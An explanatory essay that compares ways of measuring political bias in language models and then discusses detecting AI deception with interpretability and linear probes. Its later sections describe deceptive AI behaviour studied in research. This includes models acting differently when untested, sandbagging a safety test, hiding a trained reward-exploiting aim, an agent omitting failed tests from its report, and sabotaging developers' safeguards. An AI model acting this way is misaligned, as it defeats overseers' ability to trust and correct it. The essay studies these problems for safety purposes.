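*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) measures bias by the faults in individual answers. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grader checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a legitimate debate, and refusing to answer without good reason.

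The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent could mean that a tenth of political responses show bias.

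*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers and graded whether the model had helped both sides with equal depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reported scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

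A one-sided essay can pass this test if the other side would get an equally good one. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so most often, in only 46 percent of responses. The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

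Under the federal order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. This process criterion concerns the developer's conduct as much as the model, and the order includes no test prompts or scores. Its one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and a critic on the left could call that choice of example partisan. A separate principle requires models to be truthful and to put accuracy first.

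In the White House budget office's guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to collect documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. Agencies may also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for applying the rules to its contracts.

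In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray proposed letting the public judge neutrality, using a standard called *maximum equal approval*. People on each side of a controversial question say whether an answer fairly includes their view, and the best answer gets as much approval as possible from each side, with equal approval on both. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval.

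Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 7,434 Americans. They took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each question. Every participant rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
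|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On these averages, Grok's default answers are as evenly liked as the balanced ones, but both sides like the balanced ones more, so Grok's are not on the frontier. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the individual issues.

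The wording of the survey question can matter. Stray's 2025 proposal asked whether an answer fairly includes a person's view. The main results of the 2026 study instead measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Answers to the two questions correlated strongly. But when GPT 5.4 switched from arguing a participant's side to presenting both, agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2 percent on average, while approval fell by up to 10 percent. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the issue does not have two sides.

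### One answer and several verdicts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should abolish the electoral college, the system that elects the president state by state. The chatbot makes equally long and well-supported cases for abolishing it and for keeping it, then adds, "On balance, I would abolish it."

This answer can pass Anthropic's main measure if a person who asks from the opposite side gets an answer of the same quality. It fails OpenAI's test because the last sentence states a political opinion as the model's own. Under the federal order, the answer alone doesn't show whether the developer broke the rule. The developer breaks it only if it deliberately built in the preference and left users unable to find out about it.

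Testing for maximum equal approval requires a survey. Suppose 70 percent of people who want abolition approve of the answer, as do 50 percent of those who oppose it. Without the last sentence, which states an opinion, the figures are 65 and 64 percent. Neither version does better with both sides, so both are on the frontier, but the shorter version ranks higher because its gap is one point instead of 20. If opponents of abolition did not mind the last sentence, the original could rank higher.

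A chatbot that refuses every political question is judged differently under different criteria. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models, and participants perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). A refusal might show no slant by that measure. OpenAI would count it as a fault, and Stray and colleagues point out that it would not necessarily win much approval from anyone.

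### The dispute over ChatGPT's answers

These differences mattered in June 2026, when the *Washington Post* published its own test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The *Post* put questions from the study by Westwood et al. to several models and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. OpenAI replied that it could not replicate the findings.

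A replication published later that year, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got similar results with the *Post*'s instructions but very different results without them. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
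| None of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Part of this dispute was about the model, and rerunning the test with different instructions largely resolved that part without examining the model's internals. The last row also depends on a choice about the criterion. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That removed a question about whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. The *Post* counted Gemini's two-sided answer to that question as balanced, but many people would find it strange to expect balance there.

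The replication also shows how often the verdict depends on the definition of bias. Under the conditions in the last row, 81.1 percent of GPT-5.5's answers gave arguments from both sides, but 72.6 percent showed at least some preference for the left. These percentages are consistent with 77 and 69 out of 95 answers. If so, at least 51 answers (77 + 69 − 95) did both, and whether they count as biased depends on whether bias means leaving out one side or preferring one.

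The result also depends on which country's politics defines the middle, since the same opinions on healthcare or taxes could easily be centrist in Stockholm and left-wing in Houston. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (October 2026) reported on about 148,000 texts that six models had written on 107 Swedish issues. Most of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out. The tasks differed from the American ones, so the studies do not contradict each other.

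Tests on fresh accounts can also miss what users see. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users asked it the same political questions with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results showing that answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, when memory was on. Only two of 576 answers gave outright voting advice. Some people would call it bias when a Democrat and a Republican get different answers to the same question. Others want a chatbot to adapt to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the solution was personalisation, because "neutral" means different things to different people.

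### What the internals could add

The replication's author suggests several reasons why models lean left. One is that they learn to rely on expert consensus, which is now closer to the Democratic position on subjects such as tariffs and vaccines. Another is that developers train models to avoid bigotry. Because bigoted posts online often appear alongside praise for Donald Trump, a model may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions.

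Both explanations predict the same left-leaning answers, so reading the answers may not show which is right. Researchers could look for the model's representation of hateful content, hold it constant, and ask again about school vouchers. If the lean disappeared, that would support the explanation about bigotry. The same method could reveal a preference that affects tasks where nobody asks for the model's opinion, such as summarising a bill. As with race in hiring models, the strength of the conclusion would depend on how good the evidence is that the edit changed nothing else.

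Finding that a model treats support for vouchers as a kind of bigotry would settle much of the dispute, since few people would defend that. The explanation about expert consensus would settle much less. Suppose researchers proved that a model argues against tariffs only because it has learned the economic evidence. People who put truth first would call the answer sound, but those who judge an answer by whether both sides approve of it equally might still object if supporters of tariffs found it unfair. Stray and colleagues limit their study to questions of value, but they think most real controversies mix values with facts. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible and offers eight ways to approximate it, leaving developers to choose among them.

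Internal evidence matters even less under the federal order. A circuit could show that a model has a political preference, but the order's test is whether the developer intended it, and the evidence for that is in training plans and company emails. Vought also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, so most agencies will probably never inspect them.

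### The case for looking inside for deception

Anyone can detect political slant in a model by collecting enough of its answers. Deception can be harder to detect, because a deceptive model might give testers the same answers as an honest one and behave differently only when it detects that nobody is testing it. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more interpretability research partly on the grounds that training could produce models that deceive people or seek power, and that such tendencies are hard to rule out from behaviour alone. Researchers who could read a model's internal computations might catch it planning to deceive. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

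The argument depends on the assumption that a model can fake its words more easily than its computations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path, perhaps the only one, to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks this view involves judging behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. Networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, and the tools for separating them make errors, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. These problems would remain even if no model tried to disguise its computations.

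Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing can make systems highly reliable if they are far more capable than people. By highly reliable, he tentatively means something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would combine the two approaches. Testers can read a model's written reasoning, set traps for it, or edit its reasoning so that it concludes it is not being tested. Interpretability is useful alongside these methods because it may fail in different cases. If a behavioural test and an internal test each miss 10 percent of deceptive models, together they miss 1 percent when their failures are unrelated, but the second test adds nothing when both miss the same models.

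Amodei and Nanda both want this research done, and they differ mainly in how much they expect from it. Their disagreement is a factual one about future methods, and more research should bring their views closer together. Nanda is unsure of his forecast, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

### Detecting lies from activations

The simplest internal lie detector is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags a lie if the total passes a threshold. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a somewhat more complex classifier on activations to separate true statements from false ones. It was right 71 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by Levinstein and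 Herrmann, showed that such classifiers can fail after simple changes, such as adding "not" to a sentence. A detector that fails on negated sentences has probably learned something that only correlates with truth in its training data.

Later probes did much better on more realistic deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in scenarios including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999, compared with about 0.7 for COMPAS. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

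One reason for caution is that most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe with those error rates would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million, but it would also wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. Only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. That percentage is the positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe cared about. The probe could still be useful for choosing which responses to examine more closely.

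A hidden aim is harder to find than a single lie, because investigators may not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three found it, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model in unusual ways, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of access to a model's weights and training data than for interpretability in particular.

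In these experiments, the researchers had instructed, trained or set up the model to deceive, so they knew which responses were deceptive. Nobody has that information for deception that arises by accident in ordinary training, so error rates there are hard to estimate. Better methods could change that, but they could not settle which cases count as deception.

### What counts as deception

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to run ten software tests. Two cannot run because a file is missing, and the other eight pass. The agent reports, "All the tests I ran passed." The sentence is true, but the user will probably believe that all ten passed.

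If deception requires a false statement, the agent has not deceived anyone. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. By that definition, the report is deceptive if the agent regularly writes this way because such reports earned high scores in training. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and colleagues, 2023) has a stricter definition, under which the agent must intend to cause a false belief that it does not itself hold.

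Interpretability could supply much of the evidence this stricter definition requires. Researchers could check whether the agent represented the missing file while it wrote the report. They could then alter its representation of what the user knows. If the agent mentions the file whenever it represents the user as already knowing about it, and leaves it out otherwise, it seems to omit the file only when doing so would keep the user ignorant. Some people would call that intent, but others would say intent requires a conscious purpose. They could accept every measurement and still deny that the agent deceived anyone.

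Role-play creates a similar problem, which directly affects error rates. One of the two datasets Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to train probes consisted of simple role-playing scenarios. Suppose a user asks for a story about a dishonest car salesman, the model writes 100 lies for the character, and a probe flags 90 of them. The probe caught 90 percent of the deception if a character's lies count, but if they don't, because the user asked for fiction and nobody was misled, all 90 flags are false alarms, even though the activations are the same.

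People also have to decide how much risk to accept. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The accuracy of that estimate is a factual question, though a very difficult one. Deciding whether the risk is low enough to release a model also requires considering what people would gain from it and who would bear the harm.

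Whether a detector is accurate enough also depends on the harm a miss could cause. If a model attempted 20 acts of sabotage, a detector that catches 95 percent of such acts would miss one on average. A company might accept that if the worst outcome were a lost afternoon's work, but doing so would be reckless if a single success could disable the company's safeguards.

### How the two disputes divide

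The disputes over political bias and deception divide quite differently, though the proportions are only rough judgments. Perhaps a quarter of the dispute over political bias is about the model: how often it leans, under which instructions, and why. Another quarter is about the world, including whether tariffs do harm, what voters on each side believe, and whether chatbots change votes. The remaining half is about the criterion. People disagree over whether neutrality means equal help, no opinions, equal approval or no partisan intent by the developer, and over which country's politics to use as the reference.

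Well over half of the dispute over deception is about the model. Developers and their critics want to know whether a system hides its aims, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and whether a detector would catch this. A smaller part is about the world, such as how often users end up with false beliefs and how much damage a hidden aim could do. Perhaps a quarter or a third is about the criterion, mostly in cases of omission and role-play and in deciding how much risk to accept.

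People who disagree about the car salesman can still agree that a model deceives its developers if it secretly sabotages their work and then denies it, because that fits every definition above. So they all have reason to want better detectors, even while they argue about other cases. Political neutrality has fewer cases that people agree on. The most widely approved kind of answer in the Berkeley study was a short one with one good paragraph for each side, but even that strikes some people as biased because it gives a paragraph to the side they oppose.
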